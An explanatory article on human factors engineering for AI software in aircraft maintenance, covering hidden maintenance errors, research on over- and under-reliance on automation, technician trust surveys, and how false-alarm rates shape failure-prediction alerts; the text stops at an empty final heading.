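# Human factors engineering for AI software in aircraft maintenance

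## How aircraft maintenance is done and where AI enters it

Aircraft maintenance is the inspection, repair and testing that keep aircraft fit to fly. Airlines and repair shops now use artificial intelligence (AI) software to predict component failures, mark damage in inspection images, answer questions using manuals and propose maintenance plans. A person then has to decide what to do with the output. Human factors engineering is the practice of designing such tools, and the work around them, to fit what people can reliably do.

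Human factors engineering in aviation began in the cockpit. During the 1940s, B-17 bombers were crashing with their wheels up, and the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated for the US Army Air Force. He recommended handles of different shapes, a wheel for the undercarriage lever and a triangle for the flap lever, and the crashes diminished at once (Flight Safety Australia, *The error of our ways*, 2014). In maintenance, however, researchers had until recently overlooked the workers, Hobbs (2008) noted in *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, a review for Australia's transport accident investigator, although by one estimate each hour of flight takes 12 hours of maintenance labour.

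### One fault, from report to release

If an airliner's flaps stop short of the position the pilot selected, the pilot writes the fault in the aircraft's logbook, which is often the only channel between crew and technicians. Hobbs reports that technicians at two US airlines told researchers they often wanted more detail, and complained about entries that described a component only as "INOP" (inoperative). Sensor readings reach the ground separately. Aircraft IT's *Airplane Health Management* describes a Boeing system that sends tyre pressure, oxygen pressure, hydraulic fluid and engine oil levels over a datalink and tracks how fast they fall.

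Either way the fault goes to maintenance control, the airline office that tracks the condition of the whole fleet. Its controllers decide whether the aircraft can fly with the fault unrepaired. They consult the minimum equipment list, which states what equipment may be not working on a flight, for how long and under what conditions. If the list does not allow the fault, the aircraft stays on the ground. If it does, the controllers defer the repair, though the captain can still refuse the aircraft.

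A planner then decides when and where the repair will happen, and finds the parts, tools and qualified staff. At the aircraft, a technician uses the tests in the manual to narrow down the possible causes, such as a stuck valve or a position sensor sending a wrong reading. The technician judges which part to replace but has no discretion over how to replace it.

The law requires aircraft maintenance to follow approved data, which consists of the manufacturer's manuals, the bulletins that add to them, and the directives in which regulators order particular work. *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) quotes the US rule, under which everyone who maintains an aircraft must use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or instructions, or other methods that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts. A colleague's memory or an AI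 system's answer does not count as approved data, even when it is correct.

Technicians do not always follow written procedures. Key and colleagues report that such failures contribute to between 40.5% and 87% of maintenance-related events, and they attribute the wide range to differences in databases, aircraft types and years. Technicians also wanted quicker, informal sources of information long before AI. In a survey that Hobbs cites, about half of airline technicians had used a "black book", a private notebook of maintenance information, in the previous six months. A possible reason is that only 13% of the US technicians who answered another survey agreed that the manual's writer understands how they do maintenance.

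Once the new part is installed, someone must check whether the repair worked. A functional check operates the system, in this case by running the flaps through their travel. Some tasks also require a duplicate inspection, in which a second qualified person examines the work. Hobbs ranks parts that nobody can assemble wrongly highest, then functional checks, duplicate inspections and the technician's own check. Finally, an authorised technician takes legal responsibility by signing the release to service, which states that the maintenance was done properly and the aircraft may fly.

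All of these steps can look complete even if the repair has not happened. Hobbs reprints a report to a confidential NASA scheme about a technician who got hydraulic fluid in both eyes while removing a hydraulic valve from a Fokker 100 with a long history of flap faults. The technician could not see for about half an hour but kept working because time was short, and apparently put the old valve back. The flap test showed no fault. Nobody noticed until the flaps failed again that the valve supposedly taken off the aircraft had the new valve's serial number.

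### Errors that stay hidden

A pilot who pulls the wrong lever usually finds out quickly. Hobbs observes that by the time pilots and air traffic controllers go home, most of their mistakes either have had consequences or never will. But crews and passengers rely on a maintenance technician's work for months or years.

The worst example is the Japan Airlines Boeing 747 that crashed in August 1985, killing 520 people. Years earlier the aircraft had scraped its tail, and a repair team had replaced the lower half of the rear pressure bulkhead, the wall that seals the back of the pressurised cabin. The instructions called for a single splice plate under three rows of rivets. For part of the join the team used two plates, which left one row of rivets to carry the load. The aircraft then made more than 12,000 flights and went through six major checks, each with a visual inspection of the bulkhead,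 before metal fatigue broke the join.

Other errors cause accidents only under particular conditions. In January 2003 an Air Midwest technician, doing the job for the first time, tightened the elevator cables of a Beech 1900D, which cut the elevator's nose-down travel to about half. The aircraft then made nine flights without an accident, all with fewer passengers and a centre of gravity further forward. On the tenth flight it was overloaded and tail-heavy. The pilots could not control its pitch, and all 21 people on board died.

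Maintenance work also passes between people who never see each other's work. The night before a Brasilia airliner crashed at Eagle Lake, Texas, in 1991, one shift removed screws from the upper left surface of the tail and did not record that it had started the task. The next shift signed the aircraft back into service. The leading edge of the stabiliser came off in flight and 14 people died. Specialists recommend that the people doing the work hand it over face to face. Hobbs found that this was standard in nuclear power and air traffic control but relatively rare in aircraft maintenance. Handovers also work better when they cover problems, possible solutions and intentions as well as completed steps.

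Much of this comes from the need to meet the departure time. Hobbs put the average cost of a gate delay for a large aircraft such as a Boeing 747-400 at $17,000 an hour, and of a cancelled flight at around $140,000. Time pressure makes people forget steps and take shortcuts. Night work adds to the problem, because technicians' memory lapses peak at around 3 to 4 a.m.

Maintenance's share of accidents depends on how causes are counted. In worldwide figures from the 2000s, maintenance was the primary cause of about 4% of accidents that destroyed a commercial jet, while flight crews' actions were the primary cause of more than 60%. The 4% excludes accidents in which maintenance was only a contributing factor. John Goglia, a former member of the US accident investigation board, found deficient maintenance implicated in 7 of 14 recent airline accidents. The sample is small, but the gap is wide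 enough to suggest that 4% understates maintenance's role.

Slow feedback is a problem for AI tools too. A technician who accepts a wrong recommendation may not find out for a year, if ever, and so has little chance to learn when the tool is unreliable. Maintenance records are also incomplete, so software trained on them has no data on some errors. In a 1998 survey of Australian technicians, over 60% said they had corrected a colleague's error without documenting it, to spare the colleague possible discipline.

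### Why a confusing screen is a safety matter

*Latent Failures in the Hangar* (Hobbs, 2004) argued that airlines employ technicians for more than the physical work of removing, repairing and installing parts. Technicians also process information, often in ways an onlooker would miss, and a growing share of that information reaches them on a screen.

User experience is software designers' term for what a product is like to use, including how quickly people find things, how much effort it takes, and whether they like the result. Human factors engineering also covers which errors the design makes likely and who would catch them. An app can be quick and pleasant to use but give an answer for the wrong variant of an aircraft.

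Small cues can lead to maintenance errors. In another report that Hobbs reprints, a technician asked a colleague how to service a constant speed drive, which turns a generator at a steady rate. The colleague showed the technician where to connect the hose and find the servicing carts. The technician took a cart labeled with the name of an engine oil on a strip of orange tape and filled the drive with the wrong oil, which the colleague noticed later.

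The Air Midwest technician had the right manual but misjudged how much of it applied. The manual had no separate procedure for cable tension because the manufacturer intended technicians to follow the whole rigging procedure. The technician and the inspector training him did only the steps that seemed relevant. One step they skipped was comparing the elevator's position with a read-out from the flight data recorder, which might have exposed the lost travel. A search tool that returned only the passages on cable tension would look helpful but invite the same mistake.

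### Four kinds of AI tool

Failure prediction software uses sensor readings, fault messages and maintenance history to send alerts about components that may be failing. Image inspection software marks areas that look damaged on photographs or video of a surface or an engine's interior. Manual search and troubleshooting assistants respond to a question or fault description with an answer, a passage from the manual or a likely cause to test for. Planning software proposes which work to do where and when, based on the tasks that are due and the available parts, staff, hangar space and aircraft.

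These tools change the order of the work as well as its speed. Boeing's *Airplane Health Management* describes a prediction product that delivers faults, alerts and recommended corrective actions before the aircraft lands, so that the maintenance team can have parts and people ready. In the faulty flaps example, the technician would then arrive already knowing the suspected cause. For planning, *Boeing, Pelico drive C-17 maintenance modernization* (Keenzel, 2026) describes a platform that shows teams which tasks depend on which others and what is delaying them. Boeing is still evaluating the platform on a military transport aircraft.

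Manufacturers have begun to connect the tools. On 20 October 2026 Boeing (2026) announced Dataliner, an AI platform for airlines' data that it developed with Microsoft. The platform combines data from individual aircraft into a picture of the fleet, and Boeing says the data stay with the airline, according to *Boeing stellt KI-Datenplattform Dataliner für Airlines vor* on the German news site airliners.de. *Boeing lance Dataliner, une nouvelle plateforme d'IA pour la maintenance aéronautique* (2026), in Le Journal de l'Aviation, reports that Dataliner will be the common base for several existing products. They include Airplane Health Management; Insight Accelerator, which airlines use to build their own failure predictions; and Maintenance Performance Toolbox, which gives technicians the information they need to resolve faults. A new product, Asset Lifecycle Planning, will run on it too.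 Boeing is also exploring whether to bring in engine makers' data, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Sees Engine OEM Role In Dataliner Platform*. None of the products named so far marks damage in images.

Boeing's case for joining its tools resembles the case for better shift handovers. Boeing's *Digital Services built on aircraft intelligence* says that when insight does not carry from one decision to the next, context gets lost and handoffs break down. That is plausible, but a joined system can carry a mistake forward just as easily. Suppose the prediction software identifies the wrong valve as faulty. The planner orders that valve, the assistant opens the manual at the page for it, and the technician sees three screens that agree, though all three depend on the same prediction. Hobbs describes the same problem between shifts, where one shift makes an error and the next continues it,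 and recommends a healthy level of scepticism in the people taking over.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Evaluating any of these tools starts with counting hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a real fault that the software reports, and a miss is one it does not. A false alarm is an alert or a marked defect where nothing is wrong. The same terms apply to people, so an inspector who looks straight at a crack and does not see it has produced a miss.

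Take an invented example in which software watches 1,000 hydraulic pumps for a month, and 20 of them are failing.

| | Pump is failing | Pump is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Software sends an alert | 15 hits | 15 false alarms |
| Software stays silent | 5 misses | 965 correct silences |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), here 15 ÷ 30 or 50%. Recall is the share of real faults that the software reports, hits ÷ (hits + misses), here 15 ÷ 20 or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all pumps that the software gets right, here 980 ÷ 1,000 or 98%. It is no use when faults are rare, because software that never sent an alert would also score 98% here.

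Boeing reports "up to 90% precision and recall" for some predictions built with Insight Accelerator. On these pumps that would mean 18 hits, 2 misses and 2 false alarms, a very good result. But "up to" describes the best cases, so an airline would want the figures for its own components.

Technicians see the effect of precision every day, when they open a panel after an alert and either find the fault or find nothing, but they notice poor recall only when a pump fails without warning. Measuring either one requires someone to establish what was wrong with each pump. If a technician replaces a pump after an alert and writes only "replaced" in the record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the alert was correct.

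## Why people trust automation too much or too little

An airline cannot tell from the precision and recall of its failure predictions how a technician will respond to an alert. One technician may replace the part without checking further, while another may ignore the alert because the last two turned up no fault. Psychologists and engineers have studied both reactions for more than forty years, mostly in cockpits and process plants, where people supervise machines that are usually right. Far fewer have studied maintenance, and some of the theory applies to maintenance better than the rest.

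### The tasks that automation leaves behind

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The plant's operators are left with the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks, and designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

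After automation, the operator's remaining job is usually to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may perform like the novice. Operators also get worse at diagnosing faults, because people recall best what they use often, and they build working knowledge of a system only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

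Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask a person to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than a person. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

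The half-hour limit matters little for troubleshooting in a hangar or at the gate, because technicians rarely sit and watch a gauge, and the aircraft can stay where it is while they think, although the delay is expensive. The limit matters more for someone who reviews hundreds of photographs of undamaged metal.

Bainbridge's argument about diagnosis applies almost entirely to aircraft maintenance. Suppose software names the right component for 19 flap faults out of 20. The technician gets plenty of practice at replacing valves but very little at working out which component is at fault. The twentieth fault is probably unusual, and the technician has less diagnostic experience than a predecessor who traced all 20 by hand. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She also suggested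 that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge also described people who would not let the automation work on its own. At one plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators switched the process to manual. In a 1980 experiment, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

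### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley of the manufacturer Honeywell gave these reactions the names that researchers still use. They called it misuse when people rely on automation too much, so that they monitor it poorly or make biased decisions, and disuse when people neglect or underuse it. These terms correspond closely to over-reliance and under-reliance.

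Trusting automation too much or too little can be harmful. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley found that disuse commonly begins with false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm did not allow for how rare the fault was. They also named a fourth category, abuse, in which designers automate a function and managers install it without properly considering the people who will work with it, so the operators' role becomes a by-product of what the machine does. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so the person who appears to be at fault may be reacting to someone else's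 decision. For example, a planner who ignores most alerts may be responding sensibly to a badly chosen threshold.

According to the same paper, trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, but use is difficult to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much.

### One alert in four stages

Someone's reliance on automation is hard to describe without saying what the automation does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published in 2000 by Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, describes automation by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For decisions, the levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without consulting anybody. Computers at the levels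 in between list options, suggest one, act once a person approves, or act unless a person objects in time.

Here is how the four stages might look for an alert about a hydraulic pump. The example is invented.

| Stage | What the software does | What people still do | A possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects pump pressure and temperature from each flight | Report noises, leaks and recent work on the system | A faulty sensor sends low readings |
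| Analysing it | Compares the trend with earlier failures and estimates that the pump is wearing out | Consider other explanations for the trend | The real cause is a leaking valve |
| Choosing an action | Recommends replacing the pump tonight | Accept, reject or postpone the recommendation | Replacement is the wrong action, or tonight is the wrong time |
| Carrying it out | Reserves a pump and drafts the work order | Replace the pump, test it and sign the release to service | The order names a pump for another variant |

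Two products sold as predictive maintenance can automate different amounts of the work. One shows the planner a falling pressure curve to interpret, while the other recommends replacing the pump tonight. The recommendation saves time but hides more of the evidence. If a sensor is reading low, an experienced technician might notice something odd in the curve, such as a sudden drop on the day someone changed the sensor. The second product would turn the same error into an ordinary-looking recommendation.

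The last row applies differently in maintenance than in a power station. Software can create orders and reserve parts, but a person still removes the pump. This gives the airline an extra chance to catch an error, provided that the technician checks whether the pump needs replacing and doesn't just follow the instruction to change it.

### Trust that matches the software

John Lee and Katrina See brought together research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes what people intend to do, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances allow. A technician who trusts a tool may not have time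 to open it, and one who distrusts it may still follow its recommendation because the aircraft leaves in 20 minutes.

Lee and See describe the goal as calibration, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do, rather than more trust. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse.

They add two measures that matter a good deal for software that covers many components. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Suppose 90% of a system's engine oil alerts are correct but only 30% of its valve alerts are. A technician who expects about 60% of all alerts to be correct may be right on average, but will trust the oil alerts too little and the valve alerts too much. Specificity is whether a person's trust applies to a particular function at a particular time or to the system as a whole.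 A technician with high specificity would trust the oil alerts more than the valve alerts, and both less for a while after a software update.

What can people base such judgements on? Lee and See group the evidence under three headings:

- **Performance** is what the automation does and has done, such as how many of the last 20 pump alerts were correct.
- **Process** is how it works, for instance that the alert responds to a slow fall in pressure.
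- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, for instance to catch wear and not sudden leaks.

Trust in automation can rest on its performance, process or purpose. Trust that rests on more than one of these tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can collapse quickly. In maintenance, performance is often the weakest basis because feedback is slow, so technicians need to know more about process and purpose. Knowing the purpose is particularly useful when the software gives no alert. If technicians know that it was not designed to detect leaks, they will not take the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no leak.

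People also form trust before they have evidence of their own. Lee and See describe how reputation and gossip influence trust, so a colleague's story can determine how a newcomer treats a tool. In field studies of workers adapting to computerised equipment, trust rested first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology operated, and finally on something like faith, by which point a worker may have stopped checking.

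### Complacency and automation bias

In 2010 Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on over-reliance in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They used "complacency" to mean failing to monitor automation closely enough. It generally appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. For example, a technician who is finishing a wheel change and answering a call from maintenance control might only glance at a diagnostic screen because it has been right all month.

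Automation bias is the tendency to let a decision aid replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It produces omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid even though other evidence contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. They found that both affect experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These conclusions are discouraging for an industry that tends to respond to errors with training, although later experiments complicate them.

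The best-known experiment on the bias is by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and the NASA researcher Mark Burdick. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The other half had only the instruments, which both groups could read and which were always correct.

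Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found that students with an automated aid responded correctly to about 59% of the events that the instruments showed but the aid failed to report. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of them. When the aid recommended something wrong, the aided students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

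These figures describe what happens when an aid fails, and they do not show that people are better off without one. A rough calculation helps here. Let *r* be the aid's recall, *s* the share of unreported events that aided people still catch, and *u* the share that unaided people catch. If people respond to every event the aid reports, they catch *r* + (1 − *r*) × *s* of all events. The aid breaks even when:

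*r* = (*u* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

With the students' results, this gives 0.38 ÷ 0.41, or about 93%. If the aid's recall had been lower than that, the students would have caught fewer events with it than with the instruments alone. At the 75% recall of the hydraulic pump example in the previous section, they would have caught about 90% of events instead of 97%.

But the students' instruments made the problems easy to see. Nobody finds 97% of failing pumps by walking around an aircraft. Suppose technicians would normally find 30% of them before they fail, and would find only 15% of those on which the software is silent. The software then breaks even at a recall of about 18%. Where people could hardly detect the fault in the first place, even a mediocre aid is likely to help. The danger is greatest where people used to do the job well and stop doing it, as with a visual check that a technician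 skips because no alert has arrived. (The calculation leaves out false alarms and wrong recommendations, which would raise the recall that an aid needs.)

Experience with a good automated system can strengthen over-reliance. Lee and See cite an experiment in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Licensed technicians may therefore be no better than students at avoiding over-reliance, even though they know more about the equipment and sign for the work.

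The word "over-reliance" can mislead. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that it may reflect a misunderstanding of the causes, which leads organisations to choose remedies that miss some of them. For example, a technician might overlook a crack that the software did not mark because the technician trusted the software too much, because marks elsewhere on the image drew attention away from the crack, or because the manager cut the inspection time when the software arrived. A lecture about complacency might help in the first case but would not help in the other two.

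Philosophers still dispute what automation bias consists of. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes an account based on mental shortcuts from one based on excessive trust. The difference matters in practice because a tired technician on a night shift may accept the software's answer as a shortcut without trusting the software much. Reducing the technician's trust would then not change the behavior.

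### What happens as automation does more

When software recommends a replacement instead of just showing a pressure curve, people have less to do on a normal day. Researchers have studied how this affects people when the software is wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments and ranked the conditions by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. It then examined routine performance, performance when the automation failed, workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on.

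More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload, but it also worsened performance after a failure and weakened situation awareness. The harm was most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the pump example, this is the change from displaying "pressure has fallen 8% in 30 flights" to displaying "replace the pump tonight".

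This suggests letting software analyse and leaving the choice to people. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives some support, reporting favourable results for aids that support a decision without recommending one. An airline should still hesitate to apply this rule everywhere, because withholding a recommendation also causes errors if the software is right 99 times in 100 and the technician would be right 90 times. The rule makes most sense where a wrong action is dangerous or hard to notice afterwards and where people can still diagnose the fault themselves.

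Specialists also disagree about whether such findings predict behaviour in complicated workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, agreed that research should move away from constrained, artificial situations. They wrote that existing models may not describe how people operate complex systems, and that this produces "a frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. Wickens, who helped create the scheme, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others would answer some of Kaber's concerns.

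The critics' objection has some merit for maintenance. In the typical experiment, one person uses one aid, which fails within the hour. In an airline, an aid's recommendation passes through maintenance control, a planner and a technician on another shift. These people may catch an error, or each may assume that somebody else has checked the recommendation. The 18 experiments are good evidence that doing less of a task makes people worse at taking over when the automation fails, but they don't show how often an airline's other checks would make up for that.

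### Whether the findings hold for present AI

Most of this research used automation that followed fixed rules. Current AI learns from data, and its developers cannot always explain a particular output. It is therefore unclear whether a 1983 paper about process plants still applies to it.

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that AI extends decades of automation research without invalidating it. They give the example of a heating system controlled by a neural network, a type of software that learns patterns from data. Its users may not know when or why the heating will switch on. Users of older automation had the same problem, but the network makes it worse because its method is harder to see. Schrills and Franke expect the familiar risks of poorly calibrated trust, lost awareness and fading skills to grow.

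*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) focuses more on how AI differs from earlier automation. End users will mostly be unable to follow an AI system's computations, however much theory they learn, so designers may need new ways to explain its advice. Language models add another difficulty because using one can feel like dealing with a person. The paper accepts that much of today's AI may be "just more automation". It says the difference is likely to begin with systems that share a goal with a person, negotiate, and change who does what during the work.

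The tools in aircraft maintenance are mostly on the near side of that line. A pump alert, a marked photograph and a proposed work schedule are all recommendations that somebody accepts or rejects, much like the aid in Skitka's simulator. Both papers rely on earlier research and neither tests people with current AI, so the case for continuity is only a strong presumption. One difference probably matters already. Technicians can learn where a rule-based system fails, because it fails in the same place each time. Software that learns from data may change with each version, so a technician's well-calibrated trust may be wrong a few months later.

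### What technicians told Dutch researchers

*Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017), produced for the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), is one of the few studies of automation among working technicians. The researcher, A.C. Nabben, interviewed 12 licensed technicians who had moved from older aircraft to highly computerised ones. Six worked for the airline KLM and had moved from the Boeing 737 to the 787, and six worked for the Dutch defence organisation and had moved from the Lynx helicopter to the NH90.

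The change the technicians described matches the step from the second stage to the third. Older aircraft gave them readings, while newer ones often gave results or recommendations, with links to the relevant manual pages. The technicians generally trusted this information and felt well supported. They also said that it could be hard to connect the logic of a proposed repair with the original problem, and that it was not always clear which data the proposal was based on.

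In Lee and See's terms, the technicians based their trust mostly on the system's performance and little on its process, meaning how it works. NLR suggests that they trusted it partly because they had seen few failures. If failures really were rare, their trust may have been well calibrated, but seeing so few also gave them little practice at recognising one.

The technicians said they had learned to follow the system's advice step by step and never to think they knew better. But they also said the automation sometimes had no correct solution, usually because nobody had programmed it for that combination of events on the aircraft. For example, one test procedure included a step to switch on the hydraulics, and the test failed if they were already on. The technician then had to work out whether the order of the steps was there for someone's safety or only because the software required it.

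When the manual had no answer, technicians were supposed to call the engineering department. Because calling risked a delay, they first tried to solve the problem themselves. They reset systems, combined pieces of information and talked to colleagues, and some shared pictures in a group chat. Bainbridge feared that this kind of diagnostic practice would disappear. The technicians kept doing it on problems the automation did not handle, partly because of the pressure for aircraft to depart on time.

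The technicians did not think their own skills were fading, but they were less sure about the next generation, who might follow the automation without questioning it. Bainbridge had made much the same prediction about plant operators. The technicians' view is limited evidence because they were judging their successors.

NLR also held two workshops with 43 maintenance instructors, who were more pessimistic. They said that technicians were losing troubleshooting skills, got no hands-on experience, and trusted the computer without knowing how it worked. Some said that technicians were getting lazy. But each workshop opened with a five-minute presentation on the automation risks found in the literature before the instructors listed the risks they saw, so it is hard to know how many they would have raised unprompted. Their views may also reflect their students more than working technicians.

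The study's twelve interviews can show how automation changes a job, but not how often it leads to a wrong repair. NLR reported that there were no validated data on failures or incidents caused by automation in maintenance, and called for long-term research. The automation in the study was also rule-based, so the technicians' trust in it is weak evidence of how they would treat a system that learns.

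### What a survey of trust in AI shows

*Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey that asked about AI directly. The researchers, at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in the United States, collected 102 complete responses online between June 2025 and February 2026. Of the respondents, 36% were technicians, 33% were maintenance managers and 30% fell under "other".

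In a study by Miller and colleagues, most respondents believed that AI makes accurate and timely decisions (72%) and that it is safe and reliable (67%). Yet only about 37% trusted it to assist with maintenance tasks, while 42% were neutral and about 21% did not trust it.

Much of the puzzle comes from how the researchers counted the middle answers. The table separates them.

| Question | Positive | Middle | Negative | Headline in the survey |
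|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with maintenance tasks | 37% | 42% neutral | 21% | 37% trust AI |
| Confident that AI makes accurate, timely decisions | 21% | 52% somewhat | 28% | 72% confident |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 28% | 38% somewhat | 34% | 67% confident |
| Would trust an AI agent to decide without my intervention | 29% | 34% neutral | 36% | 70% do not trust AI to decide |

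The 72% counted as confident in AI includes everyone who was "somewhat confident", and only 21% were very or extremely confident. The 70% counted as not trusting AI to decide includes all the neutral answers, and only 36% actually disagreed. The survey thus counts people in the middle as confident in one place and as distrustful in another. No single rule for classifying them is exactly right, because "somewhat confident" is a mild yes and "neutral" is not, but the results are reasonably consistent. Most respondents had moderate confidence in AI, and only about a third would object to letting it decide alone.

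The answers about control are much clearer. About 89% said it was very or extremely important to be able to override an AI system and to stay informed and engaged, and about 80% said the same of understanding how it makes decisions. It is easy to agree that these are important, but the majorities are so large that they don't depend on how the middle answers are counted.

Even a random sample of 102 people would give the 37% a margin of error of more than nine percentage points either way. Miller and colleagues do not report how they recruited the respondents or how many had used an AI tool at work, yet their conclusion refers to maintenance personnel who use AI. The trust question also did not name a tool. An engine monitoring system and a chatbot could warrant very different levels of trust, so "neutral" may be the sensible answer for someone who cannot tell which one the question means.

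The survey also measured only what people said, which can differ greatly from what they do. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected more of its failures than people who scored low (53.4% against 18.7%) when its reliability stayed constant. Trust scores from a survey therefore can't establish whether technicians are checking the software's work. Finding out requires watching what they do when a recommendation is wrong.

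Miller and colleagues conclude that the industry needs to build greater trust. Their suggestions include explainable systems, better training and more reliable software, all of which could help technicians judge an alert. But increasing trust for its own sake could lead to unnecessary work. If half of a system's pump alerts are false alarms, technicians who trusted the alerts more would remove more working pumps.

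## Failure predictions and the cost of false alarms

Failure prediction software has to find a few failing components among thousands of sound ones, so even a good model may send more false alarms than correct alerts. How many false alarms an airline should tolerate depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed failures, and on how technicians behave after several false alarms.

### From a sensor to a work order

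A valve on the Boeing 737 MAX shows how an alert comes about. The fan air modulating valve controls the cooling air that keeps hot air drawn from the engine below 390°F. Messages about this valve became a leading cause of schedule disruptions across the fleet, according to three Boeing engineers in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (Sindewald, Latini and Rice, 2025). The supplier found that the main cause of failure was a torn seal in the actuator, the part that moves the valve.

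Sensors record the air's pressure and temperature and the valve's position. How the aircraft sends this data affects how early an alert arrives. Snapshots go to the ground by satellite during the flight but contain the least information. A full-flight recording contains far more, typically one reading per second, but the aircraft sends it only after landing, and transmission and processing usually take a day or two. Boeing built its first alert for the valve on full-flight recordings, then removed the delay by moving the same detection onto the aircraft.

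Software reduces the readings to a few measures, such as how slowly the valve moves, and a model combines these into a score. A higher score means that recent flights look more like those that preceded past failures. Someone has to choose the threshold score at which the software sends an alert. An engineer or maintenance controller then reviews the alert and looks for other explanations, such as a faulty sensor or recent work on the system. If the reviewer accepts the alert, a planner creates a work order for a test or a replacement. An alert can prevent a failure only if someone acts on it, and before one accident to a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter, the software had already detected the fault.

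Raising the alert threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed failures, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both, an airline needs a better model or better data.

### Why most alerts about a rare failure can be wrong

In an invented example, an airline monitors 2,000 valves for 50 weeks, which gives 100,000 component-weeks, 100 of which end in a failure. The airline uses a model that predicts failures with 90% recall, so it predicts 90 of them. The model's false alarm rate, the share of failure-free component-weeks that produce an alert, is 1%.

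| | False alarm rate of 1% | False alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 47% |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, 92% of alerts are wrong, because sound component-weeks outnumber failing ones by 999 to 1. Even 1% of the sound component-weeks produces far more alerts than the failures do. People easily misread the rate as the share of alerts that are wrong.

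Precision depends on how often the component fails as well as on the model. If the same model, with the same 90% recall and 1% false alarm rate, monitored a valve that failed ten times as often, it would send 900 correct alerts and 990 false alarms. Precision would be about 48%, slightly better than the airline would get by cutting the false alarm rate tenfold on the more reliable valve. A supplier's precision figure for a component that fails often is therefore a poor guide to the model's precision on a reliable one.

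An alert can also become less useful when the component it monitors is improved. The supplier of the 737 MAX valve has introduced a modification that greatly reduces the failures. The old alerts are obsolete for modified valves, and Boeing is suppressing them for airlines that report having made the change. Modifying the valves has taken years and is still under way because so many needed it. Airlines now want predictions for the modified valve too, but Sindewald and colleagues say its failure modes are less clear. The supplier is changing a controller so that it also transmits measurements of the electric current in the valve's motor, which Boeing expects to be the key to predicting those failures.

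### When an alert is worth acting on

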